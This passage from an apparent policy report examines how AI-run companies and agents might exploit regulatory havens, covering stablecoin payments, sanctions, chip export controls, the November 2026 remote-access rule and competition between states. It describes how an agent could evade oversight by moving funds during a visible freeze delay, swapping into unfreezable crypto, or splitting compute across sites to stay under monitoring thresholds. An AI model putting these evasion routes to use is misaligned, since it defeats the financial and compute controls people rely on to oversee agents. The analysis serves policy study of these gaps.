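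The pardon didn't cover the company or return its $4.3 billion. But owners of other offshore firms may now expect to settle with Washington later, which weakens the threat of prison. In June 2026, after reports that Iranians had used Binance to evade sanctions, a group of Senate Democrats asked the government how it was supervising the exchange, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*. Binance was still the world's largest exchange in October, according to PBS News' *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (2026).

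This is a problem for any other government that hopes to use the dollar against an AI firm, because it would need an American administration to agree, and the firm might have allies in that administration. The settlement also depended on a founder who wanted to travel, keep his fortune and avoid a long prison sentence, and a memberless company controlled by software has no such person.

### When agents pay

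Agents can already pay by card. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced services that replace the card number with a digital credential for a particular agent. The owner can limit what the agent buys, and the bank can cancel the credential. For a government, these payments are much like any other card payment, except that the record may also identify the agent.

A stablecoin payment avoids the correspondent banks. A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. In May 2025, the American crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402, a payment protocol that lets an agent pay a website in a few steps.

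1. The agent asks the site for something, such as a data file.
2. The site replies with a price and a wallet address.
3. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins to that address.
4. The site checks the payment and sends the file.

The agent doesn't need an account with the site or a bank, and the exchange can take seconds. But the stablecoin's issuer can still intervene. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any wallet from moving their tokens. According to the compliance firm AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2025, and Circle froze about $109 million.

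The United States may therefore have more control over stablecoins than over bank transfers in one respect. New York banks can stop a dollar payment only when it passes through them, while an issuer can freeze tokens sitting in a wallet anywhere in the world. Circle is American. Tether is based in El Salvador but keeps most of its reserves in American government debt, which gives it a strong reason to cooperate. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Foreign issuers must also comply with such orders if they want exchanges to offer their tokens to Americans.

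But an agent can move money faster than an issuer can freeze it. Tether needs several people to approve a freeze, and for years the first approval was visible on the public blockchain before the freeze took effect. AMLBot found in 2025 that wallet owners had moved about $78 million during such delays, one of which lasted 44 minutes. An agent that watched for the first approval could empty its wallet within seconds. Issuers could fix this by collecting the approvals privately and publishing them together.

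The agent could also exchange its stablecoins for bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in crypto, mostly ether, from the exchange Bybit, in one of the largest thefts ever. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said less than 4% had been frozen and about 28% could no longer be traced. Investigators around the world were looking for that money, and an agent with a few thousand dollars would attract far less attention.

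Governments have also had trouble acting against software that hides where crypto came from. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes users' coins. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the parts nobody could change or control were not property, so the Treasury had no power to block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. Prosecutors won a conviction against one of the program's developers, but this again depended on finding a person they could arrest.

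An agent that holds only bitcoin still needs customers who will pay in it. The studies of spam and PayPal suggest that most people won't, but they covered only human customers. The habit and inconvenience that keep people paying by card wouldn't apply to an agent that already has a crypto wallet, so closing card accounts would be much less effective against companies that sell mainly to other agents.

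So far, these sales seem to be small. Coinbase reported in December 2025 that x402 had handled more than 100 million payments, but many were for a few cents, and an unknown number were tests or speculation in new tokens. In March 2026 the data firm Artemis estimated that x402 payments totaled only tens of thousands of dollars a day. Agents have improved quickly since then, so both figures could be well out of date. McKinsey and Artemis estimated that genuine stablecoin payments of all kinds came to about $390 billion in 2025, a tiny share of payments worldwide.

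### Banks that leave whole countries

Pressure on banks also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year from the account of a small bank in Belize, and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance each year that the account will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the New York bank will close the account even though the Belizean bank is very probably honest. More careful checks might reduce the risk, but could cost more than the account earns.

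Many banks seem to have reasoned this way. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments grew. Most of Belize's banks lost important correspondents around 2015. A Californian bank had handled much of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home. In February 2015, it closed the accounts of the companies that transferred this money, which families in Somalia depended on for food and school fees.

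Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas and colleagues found that when local banks in emerging European economies lost their correspondent banks, their business customers exported less and made up only part of the loss by selling more at home. These companies' total revenue and employment fell. Fines and low profits both contributed to the closure of correspondent relationships worldwide, so regulation isn't responsible for all of this damage.

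A country that registered many anonymous AI-run companies could lose its correspondent banks in the same way. This would give its government a strong reason to supervise these companies, as Latvia's had after ABLV. But losing the banks would also hurt local importers and families who receive money from abroad, and a small country might lose its banking links because of a few hundred companies that are only registered there.

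### Rival payment systems

Governments that fear American sanctions have tried to build ways around the dollar. Russia began developing its own bank messaging system in 2014, and China opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) for payments in yuan in 2015. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany, all American allies, set up a company called INSTEX to help European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. Most large European firms had too much American business to risk using it, and it completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

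CIPS has been much more successful. It handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024, though that is only about a twentieth of what CHIPS, the main private clearing system for large dollar payments, handles in a year. An AI company with Chinese customers could already collect its income in yuan through banks with no ties to New York. It would then depend on Chinese banks and on the Chinese government, which showed with Manus that it is willing to intervene in AI firms abroad.

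The United States therefore has a reason to save its strongest measures for serious cases. Other governments might support cutting off a bank that serves AI-run fraudsters, because they have victims of their own to protect. If Washington also cut off banks to enforce ordinary licensing rules for AI, more countries would have a reason to move their trade to payment systems it can't control, and the measure would be less effective when it was needed to stop a dangerous agent.

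## Using control of chips and data centres

An AI company that takes payment in yuan or bitcoin can avoid New York's banks, but its agents still need chips. Nearly all the best AI chips depend on American technology, and the United States uses this to control who can get them abroad. Since 2022 it has tried to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. They have responded by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting them in Southeast Asia, and the United States has repeatedly revised its rules in response. This is probably the largest case so far of AI firms moving part of their business abroad to avoid a restriction.

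### Few makers and large buildings

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that can influence these three firms can affect almost every advanced AI data centre in the world. Company registration can't be controlled through a few suppliers in this way, because almost any country can offer it.

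Chips are also harder to move and hide than money or model weights. Nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. Nvidia's H100, its top chip in 2023, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and cooling. A site with 60,000 of them uses about 84 megawatts, as much as some 70,000 American homes. The local electricity company will know about a site that large, and analysts can find it in satellite images.

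Small installations lack this visibility. A server with eight H100s fits in an ordinary equipment rack, where it looks much like any other server.

### The foreign direct product rule

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law also covers some goods that other countries make with American technology. For AI chips, the rule applies to a chip above a set level of performance if it meets either of two conditions:

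- The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as design tools.
- The plant that made it relies on major equipment that is itself a direct product of American technology.

Every leading chip plant uses some American equipment, so the second condition alone covers most advanced chips. Suppose TSMC makes a chip in Taiwan, another Taiwanese firm builds it into a server, and a data centre in Malaysia buys the server. The sale can need an American licence even though none of these steps happened in the United States, and so can a later resale to Indonesia. Because the rule depends on how the chip was made, its owner can't escape it by moving the chip to another country, the way a shipowner can escape a flag state's rules by changing flags.

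In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips, although neither company is American. But the rule works only if the manufacturer knows who the real customer is. In 2024 TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a TSMC chip found in a Huawei AI processor matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

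The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, later extended this approach to more chip-making equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For advanced AI chips, the rule now applies whatever country the chip is going to, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

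### Buying through subsidiaries

The first controls, in October 2022, mostly restricted shipments to China itself. Nvidia soon designed slower chips that fell just under the limits and sold them in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. From 17 November 2023, it also required exporters to have a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters therefore needed a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, even if it took delivery in Malaysia.

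This test is much harder to avoid than one based on where a company is registered, because setting up another subsidiary makes no difference. But it still depends on the exporter identifying the real parent. A company that moves its headquarters, as Manus did, might also pass the test while keeping many of its ties to China.

The headquarters test then became unclear by accident. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its new AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, and exporters could reasonably wonder whether the test still applied. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. Nobody has said publicly how many chips companies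 exported this way, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security settled the question on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the headquarters test had applied throughout. But the guidance didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, so those that had bought chips during the year of confusion could keep running them, at least for the time being.

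### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import, even without any confusion about the headquarters test.

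Several Chinese companies have used AI chips located abroad. 황 (2026), in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*, cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia had attracted many of these centres with cheap land and electricity. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*.

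This fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage almost perfectly, because the company did the same work on the same kind of chip and only the chip's owner and location changed. It is less clear whether this was an abuse. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) argues that the Malaysian route was largely a system the American government chose, and for good reasons. He has a point about the choice, since BIS had published its position on cloud computing long before anyone rented a Blackwell chip. But a restriction meant to keep Chinese labs short of computing power clearly achieved little if they could rent the same power in a nearby country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

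In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access, but the bill had not become law by early December. Also in January, BIS loosened the controls on shipments to China by starting to consider applications to export chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but computes at about the same speed. Under conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen for unauthorised remote users. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the change could allow exports of up to one million chips.

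### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the renting of computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls. An exporter or reseller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that fail the headquarters test.

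The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

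12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

This agrees with an earlier White House figure, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 chips. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. A Blackwell B200 counts for about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them would reach it, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have been almost seven times the limit.

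The rule has several other parts that affect how easy it is to avoid:

- It covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers can't simply switch them to Chinese ones.
- A seller can't escape it by putting the American chips inside a foreign-made machine.
- Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
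- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limit on remote access.

*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. The rule therefore puts pressure on havens as well as on the companies that use them. It also gives American cloud firms an easier route into Malaysia than their local rivals have, even though President Trump has vowed to tax firms that build data centres abroad.

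Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they don't get one, they must stop serving those companies or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't switch off a server in Johor, but it can stop the owner from buying more chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator earns $40 million a year from Chinese customers and expects to earn $200 million a year from expanding with new Nvidia chips. By the earlier formula, and ignoring other costs, it should drop the Chinese customers if it thinks keeping them brings a more than 20% chance of losing its chip supply. An operator with no plans to expand has much less to lose, although it will eventually need to replace its old chips.

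A company could also stay under the threshold at every data centre by splitting its work, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected sites. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running agents, since those on different servers rarely need to exchange much data.

### The first weeks

The rule is only a few weeks old, but its early effects seem large. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an index price for renting Nvidia's B300 chip of $7.72 an hour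 at the end of October and $7.19 by 24 November. Lost Chinese demand could explain this 7% fall, but rental prices also fall for other reasons.

Private companies have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told smaller cloud firms that they won't supply them if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The rule allows such customers up to 12 million TPP. The sellers seem to have decided, like the New York banks that closed accounts in Belize, that checking a customer costs more than the customer is worth.

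Chinese developers expect delays to new models. People familiar with the matter told reporters that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the release until 2027. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

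Distillation is a way around the chip controls, since a developer that trains on an American model's output benefits from the computing power used to train that model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated use of this method. Developers can also use smaller models. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

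SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more of their models at home and use overseas data centres mainly to run them. If that happens, the rule will have moved more training, the hardest part of the work, back into China, where it will use up scarce chips.

Malaysia has also started to respond and is considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. Latvia reacted similarly when its banks came under American pressure. Malaysia has more to lose by resisting such pressure than a country that only registers companies, because its data centres have cost billions of dollars and can't be moved.

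### Smuggling and enforcement

Some companies get restricted chips by smuggling them, with no legal argument for doing so. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts each, this would be roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, but the wide range of the older one indicates how little anyone can measure directly.

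Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer, is the most prominent suspected case of chip diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, the shipments would have looked like ordinary sales to a data-centre company until someone checked whether the chips were still there.

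BIS can't do much of this checking itself. In recent years it has had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The November rule leaves most of the work to exporters, chip plants and data centres, which must investigate who owns or controls their customers. An exporter breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but American export law counts deliberately ignoring the signs as knowledge. This gives sellers a reason to ask questions, though a seller who wants a $100 million order may be tempted to accept a weak answer.

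Political will may be as scarce as inspectors. 황 cites an Axios report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, delayed a crackdown on smuggling that President Trump had ordered. BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Enforcement could therefore weaken if the Treasury and the Council lose interest.

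### Checks by cloud providers

Export controls mainly limit who can get chips. A government that wants to know what people do with them could ask the companies that rent them out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving these compute providers duties like those of banks. The providers would protect the models on their servers, keep records of large customers, check what those customers do, and cut off any that break the rules.

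A provider can do a surprising amount of this without reading a customer's files. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The provider verifies the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to train a leading model, including the people who ultimately own the customer.
2. It works out the most computing that the customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented. It already has these figures for billing.
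3. It looks at how busy the chips are and how much data they send one another, which helps to distinguish training a model from running one.
4. If the total passes a legal threshold, or the pattern doesn't match what the customer declared, the provider reports it.
5. The government can then order the provider to pause the work or close the account.

The provider can't see what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but these methods were not ready for ordinary use when they wrote. They also expect some customers to disguise their work or spread it over several accounts and providers. Providers could catch some of this by tracking how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, and by comparing records with each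 other.

Their plan built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told American providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the reporting rules took effect.

Heim and colleagues also expect that if one country acts alone, even one with as much of the market as the United States, some customers and providers will move to places with less oversight. Malicious users and people running risky projects would have the most reason to go. Moving might be easy, because data centres are already spread around the world and customers can reach them from anywhere. They suspect that some governments, particularly those sceptical of AI risks, will invite this business, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. One of their answers is to sell advanced chips only to countries that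 adopt the checks. The November rule already uses chip supply to put pressure on data centres abroad, though only to restrict Chinese customers.

The scheme has two other gaps, which have little to do with borders. First, companies such as Google train their models in their own data centres, so as providers they would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers to address this. Second, they designed the scheme for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips, so a provider that follows it would have no duty to look into someone who rents eight.

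### How many chips agents need

Training a leading model and running agents require such different amounts of computing power that one threshold can't cover both. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a level that the largest models have since passed. Heim and colleagues estimate that this needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if the chips average 34% of their top speed. Nvidia's own figure for top speed gives a lower number. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

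10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 38,000 chips

Either figure is at least 50 times the November threshold. With only 760 chips, the same training run would take more than 12 years.

Running a model needs far fewer chips, and the first constraint is memory. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter open-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the model. The number of agents the server can support depends on how quickly it produces tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Suppose it produces 5,000 tokens a second in total and each working agent uses 50 a second. It can then run 100 agents at once, so 5,000 agents would need 50 servers, or 400 chips.

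| Task | H100s needed | Compared with the November threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 38,000 to 60,000 | 50 to 80 times |
| Run 5,000 agents on a trillion-parameter model | 400 | About half |
| Run one agent on the same model | 8 | About 1% |
| Run one agent on a 30-billion-parameter model | None; a good gaming card is enough | Negligible |

The second row depends heavily on the assumed speeds. If the server ran at only 1,000 tokens a second because the agents had long documents to read, 5,000 agents would need 2,000 chips and would exceed the threshold. But the last two rows would stay almost the same under any reasonable assumption. No government could find a single agent from its electricity use, and a rule strict enough to cover that agent would also cover large numbers of ordinary businesses and people who play video games.

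Controlling chips therefore seems a good way to limit who can train leading models, and perhaps how large an AI-run company can grow in one place, but it does little to stop a small agent from moving abroad. A cloud provider can still close a reported agent's account, and Heim and colleagues mention shutting down AI systems that behave like computer worms. But someone has to notice the agent's behaviour first, because the amount of computing it uses won't reveal it.

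### Cheaper models and Chinese chips

A limit defined by a number of chips also restricts AI capability less each year. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

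If the whole fall came from needing fewer chips, the 400 chips for 5,000 agents would shrink to about 31 after a year and two or three after two years. The real number will fall more slowly, because part of the fall comes from better chips, each of which counts for more TPP. Even so, a threshold that limits a company to several thousand agents today might allow it hundreds of thousands of equally capable ones within a few years. BIS could keep lowering the threshold, but exporters and data centres would then have many more customers to check. The controls should stay effective for longer on the leading models of the day, which will still need huge numbers of chips. They can delay other countries' access to a new capability, but once a developer releases the weights of a model with that capability, small operators need only enough chips to run the model.

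The other long-term problem is that China is building its own chip industry. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports that the Chinese government has ordered all new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, and argues that American restrictions backfired by encouraging investment in Chinese chips. That is plausible, but loosening the restrictions doesn't seem to slow the shift to domestic chips. The Institute for Security and Technology found no sign that the sale of H200s was changing China's plans to replace American technology.

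For now, China makes far fewer chips than it wants. The Institute for Progress calculated that a million H200s would provide about four times as much computing power as all the chips China could make in 2026. This implies that China could make the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s that year, enough for six or seven simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. American companies have much more computing power than that, and Chinese developers will probably want everything their own factories can make.

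However, a haven for AI agents wouldn't need many chips. The 400 chips for 5,000 agents are less than 0.2% of China's estimated output for the year, so China could supply several small countries without noticeably slowing its own developers. The foreign direct product rule might still formally apply. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export law, because they were probably designed or made with American technology. A company that wants to buy from Nvidia in future will take that warning seriously, but a haven that already relies on Chinese chips has much less reason to.

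## How states compete for AI firms

A haven for AI agents needs chips and a willing government. Whether a government is willing depends on what it expects to gain from the firms it attracts and how much they would harm its own residents. The usual fear is a race to the bottom, in which states keep relaxing their rules to win firms from one another until none has useful limits left. A simple game-theory model shows when that would happen.

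### A game between two states

Two similar states each choose strict or lax rules for AI firms. If both are strict, no firm has a reason to move, and that outcome counts as zero for each state. Four amounts determine the rest:

- g is what a state gains each year, in taxes, wages and investment, by being the only lax one.
- l is what the strict state loses when those firms leave.
- d is the harm that a state's own lax rules do to its residents.
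- x is the harm that the other state's lax rules do to them, for example when its agents defraud people across the border.

Suppose g and l are both $5 billion, d is $3 billion and x is $4 billion.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −9, B: +2 |
| A is lax | A: +2, B: −9 | A: −7, B: −7 |

A does better by going lax whether B is strict (+2 instead of 0) or lax (−7 instead of −9). B reasons the same way, so both go lax and lose $7 billion each, although each would have preferred that both stay strict.

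In general, a state gains by undercutting a strict rival if g > d, and by matching a lax one if l > d. The harm from abroad, x, doesn't affect either choice, because a state suffers it whatever its own rules are. A government that cares only about its own residents will therefore be most tempted to relax rules on activities whose victims live elsewhere, such as online fraud.

Other values give different results. If d is $8 billion, each state prefers strict rules whatever the other does, so there is no race. If d lies between g and l (for example, if g is $2 billion, d is $3 billion and l is $5 billion), each state wants to do what the other does. Neither would start a race, but a government that expected its rival to start one would relax its rules too. Governments that see AI as a contest for military power may think this way, since they fear losing their AI firms more than they want to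 attract new ones.

The states may also be very different. A small island might earn $200 million a year from registering AI-run companies and suffer only $20 million of harm, because nearly all the companies' customers are abroad. A large neighbour that loses the $200 million would still be worse off matching the island's rules if doing so exposed its residents to $3 billion of harm. The island then becomes a haven while the neighbour stays strict, which is roughly how tax havens and open ship registries began.

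A strict state can also change the payoffs without its rival's agreement by applying its rules to anyone who sells to its residents. Many firms would then save little by moving. If that cut g and l from $5 billion to $1 billion, both would be below the $3 billion of harm, and strict rules would again be the better choice for each state.

### Regulators and firms

The firms in this game only move to where the rules are lighter, while *AI regulation* gives them a more active part. In its game, described earlier, a state regulates, firms comply or evade, and the state then tolerates the evasion or extends its reach. In a summary of that study, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain that a government may also decide not to regulate, either because the harm looks small, enforcement would cost too much, or firms have captured the regulator so that it serves their interests instead of the public's.

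A game like this is easiest to solve from the end. Suppose one firm's evasion costs residents $20 million a year, and pursuing it abroad would cost the government $30 million. The government will tolerate the evasion, and a firm that knows this will evade whenever evading is cheaper than complying. If pursuit cost only $10 million, the threat would be believable, and the firm would have to choose between complying and leaving. A strict law may therefore deter nobody if firms can see that enforcing it abroad would cost more than it saves.

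National governments have to choose between two risks, arbitrage and market fragmentation. A country with open borders and stricter rules than its neighbours invites arbitrage. It can prevent this by extending its law abroad, or by requiring firms to use local data or locally approved models. But if many countries do this in different ways, the market fragments, and firms have to build a separate product for each country or leave some markets. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and five groups of countries split the cost equally, at $200 million each. If every group insists on its own training rules, each may have to pay for a $1 billion model by itself, and the poorer groups may get an inferior model or none.

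Common rules would reduce both risks, but Lancieri and colleagues thought in 2025 that countries were unlikely to agree on them soon because AI is too closely tied to national security and industrial policy. They expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them, such as computing power or training data, and cooperate elsewhere when it benefits them. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits this forecast well. They also warned that rules might converge because firms had persuaded governments everywhere to drop them.

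### How strict rules spread

Competition between states can also raise standards. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). American law gave California a special right to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cars that met the limits, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standards closer to California's. German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they exported to America, which made Germany more willing to support tighter limits in Europe.

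Vogel's explanation overlaps with Bradford's Brussels effect but emphasizes politics more. A firm that has already paid to meet a strict rule has reason to want its rivals to pay too, so the strict state gains allies in laxer states. Lancieri and colleagues give a more recent example, Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. This was an easy case because keeping a second kind of socket would have had little benefit for anyone.

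Something similar has happened with AI. California passed SB 53, a law on the safety of leading AI models, in September 2025. In December, New York's governor signed a comparable law after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's. New York had no such law before, but its legislature had originally passed a bill stricter than California's. California's law therefore raised New York's standards but also left them lower than they might have been.

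The California effect works best for rules about the product itself. A customs officer can test a car's exhaust, but can't tell from the car how much the factory polluted. Regulators in a large market can likewise require an agent to identify itself to customers, but they can't tell from the agent whether its owner holds the required reserves. A competitor from a lax state could sell an identical agent without the reserves unless the regulators also checked foreign sellers' accounts.

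Some economists see a benefit in competition even when it lowers standards, because governments write bad rules as well as good ones. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) describe both the fear of a race to the bottom and this more favorable view, that capital may go where it is more useful if banks can escape costly rules. In the two-state game, a bad rule has a negative d, meaning that residents would be better off without it. Competition will push both states to drop such a rule, and both will benefit.

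Competition can remove good rules as well as bad ones. With g and l at $5 billion, it removes both a rule that costs residents $1 billion a year and one that saves them $3 billion. Romano's defence of competition for company charters relied on investors to tell good rules from bad, but strangers harmed by an AI agent have no similar influence over where its owner registers.

### Whether rules make firms move

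Both g and l depend on how many firms would really move, which economists have measured in several other industries.

The longest-running debate is about pollution havens, countries whose weak environmental rules attract dirty industries. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, describe the evidence as mixed, with effects that are often small and depend heavily on how researchers measure regulation. An OECD working paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?*, found that stricter policies had no significant effect on a country's overall trade in manufactured goods. Stricter policies put the country's dirty industries at a disadvantage and gave its cleaner ones a corresponding advantage, but these effects were much smaller than those of lowering trade barriers.

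The industries with the highest pollution costs are often the hardest to move. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) found this in American manufacturing, and also found that environmental costs were a small part of most industries' total costs. A cement works has to be near its limestone and its customers, so its owner may accept an expensive rule that would drive away a maker of circuit boards.

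Bank lending moves more easily between countries. Houston and colleagues used surveys of each country's banking rules to study lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They measured the yearly growth of one country's bank claims on another, allowing for differences in wealth, distance, language and legal systems. Claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most, when the average growth rate was only 2.9%. Over ten years, $100 billion of claims would grow to about $133 billion at the average rate, but to only about $107 billion at a rate 2.25 points lower.

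Banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in laxer ones. *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows* (2015) found that between 2003 and 2013 the most internationally active American banks, too, were more likely to enter countries with laxer capital and disclosure rules, and to leave countries that restricted their activities more.

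But light rules had a much stronger effect in rich countries with strong property and creditor rights. Houston and colleagues conclude that lax regulation alone doesn't attract much capital, because banks also want to get their money back. HavenCo's customers may have had a similar concern about their servers. Countries may also have changed their rules in response to the flow of money. The researchers tested for this with several statistical methods and their results held, but they accept that it is hard to rule out.

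It is less clear whether this movement did any damage. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 deals in which a bank took control of one in another country. The buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries. Share prices rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter, which they read as a sign of benign arbitrage, and Karolyi later wrote that not all regulatory arbitrage is cause for concern. A buyer from a stricter country might well improve a badly run bank. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so they can also rise because a bank has found a way to take risks at taxpayers' expense.

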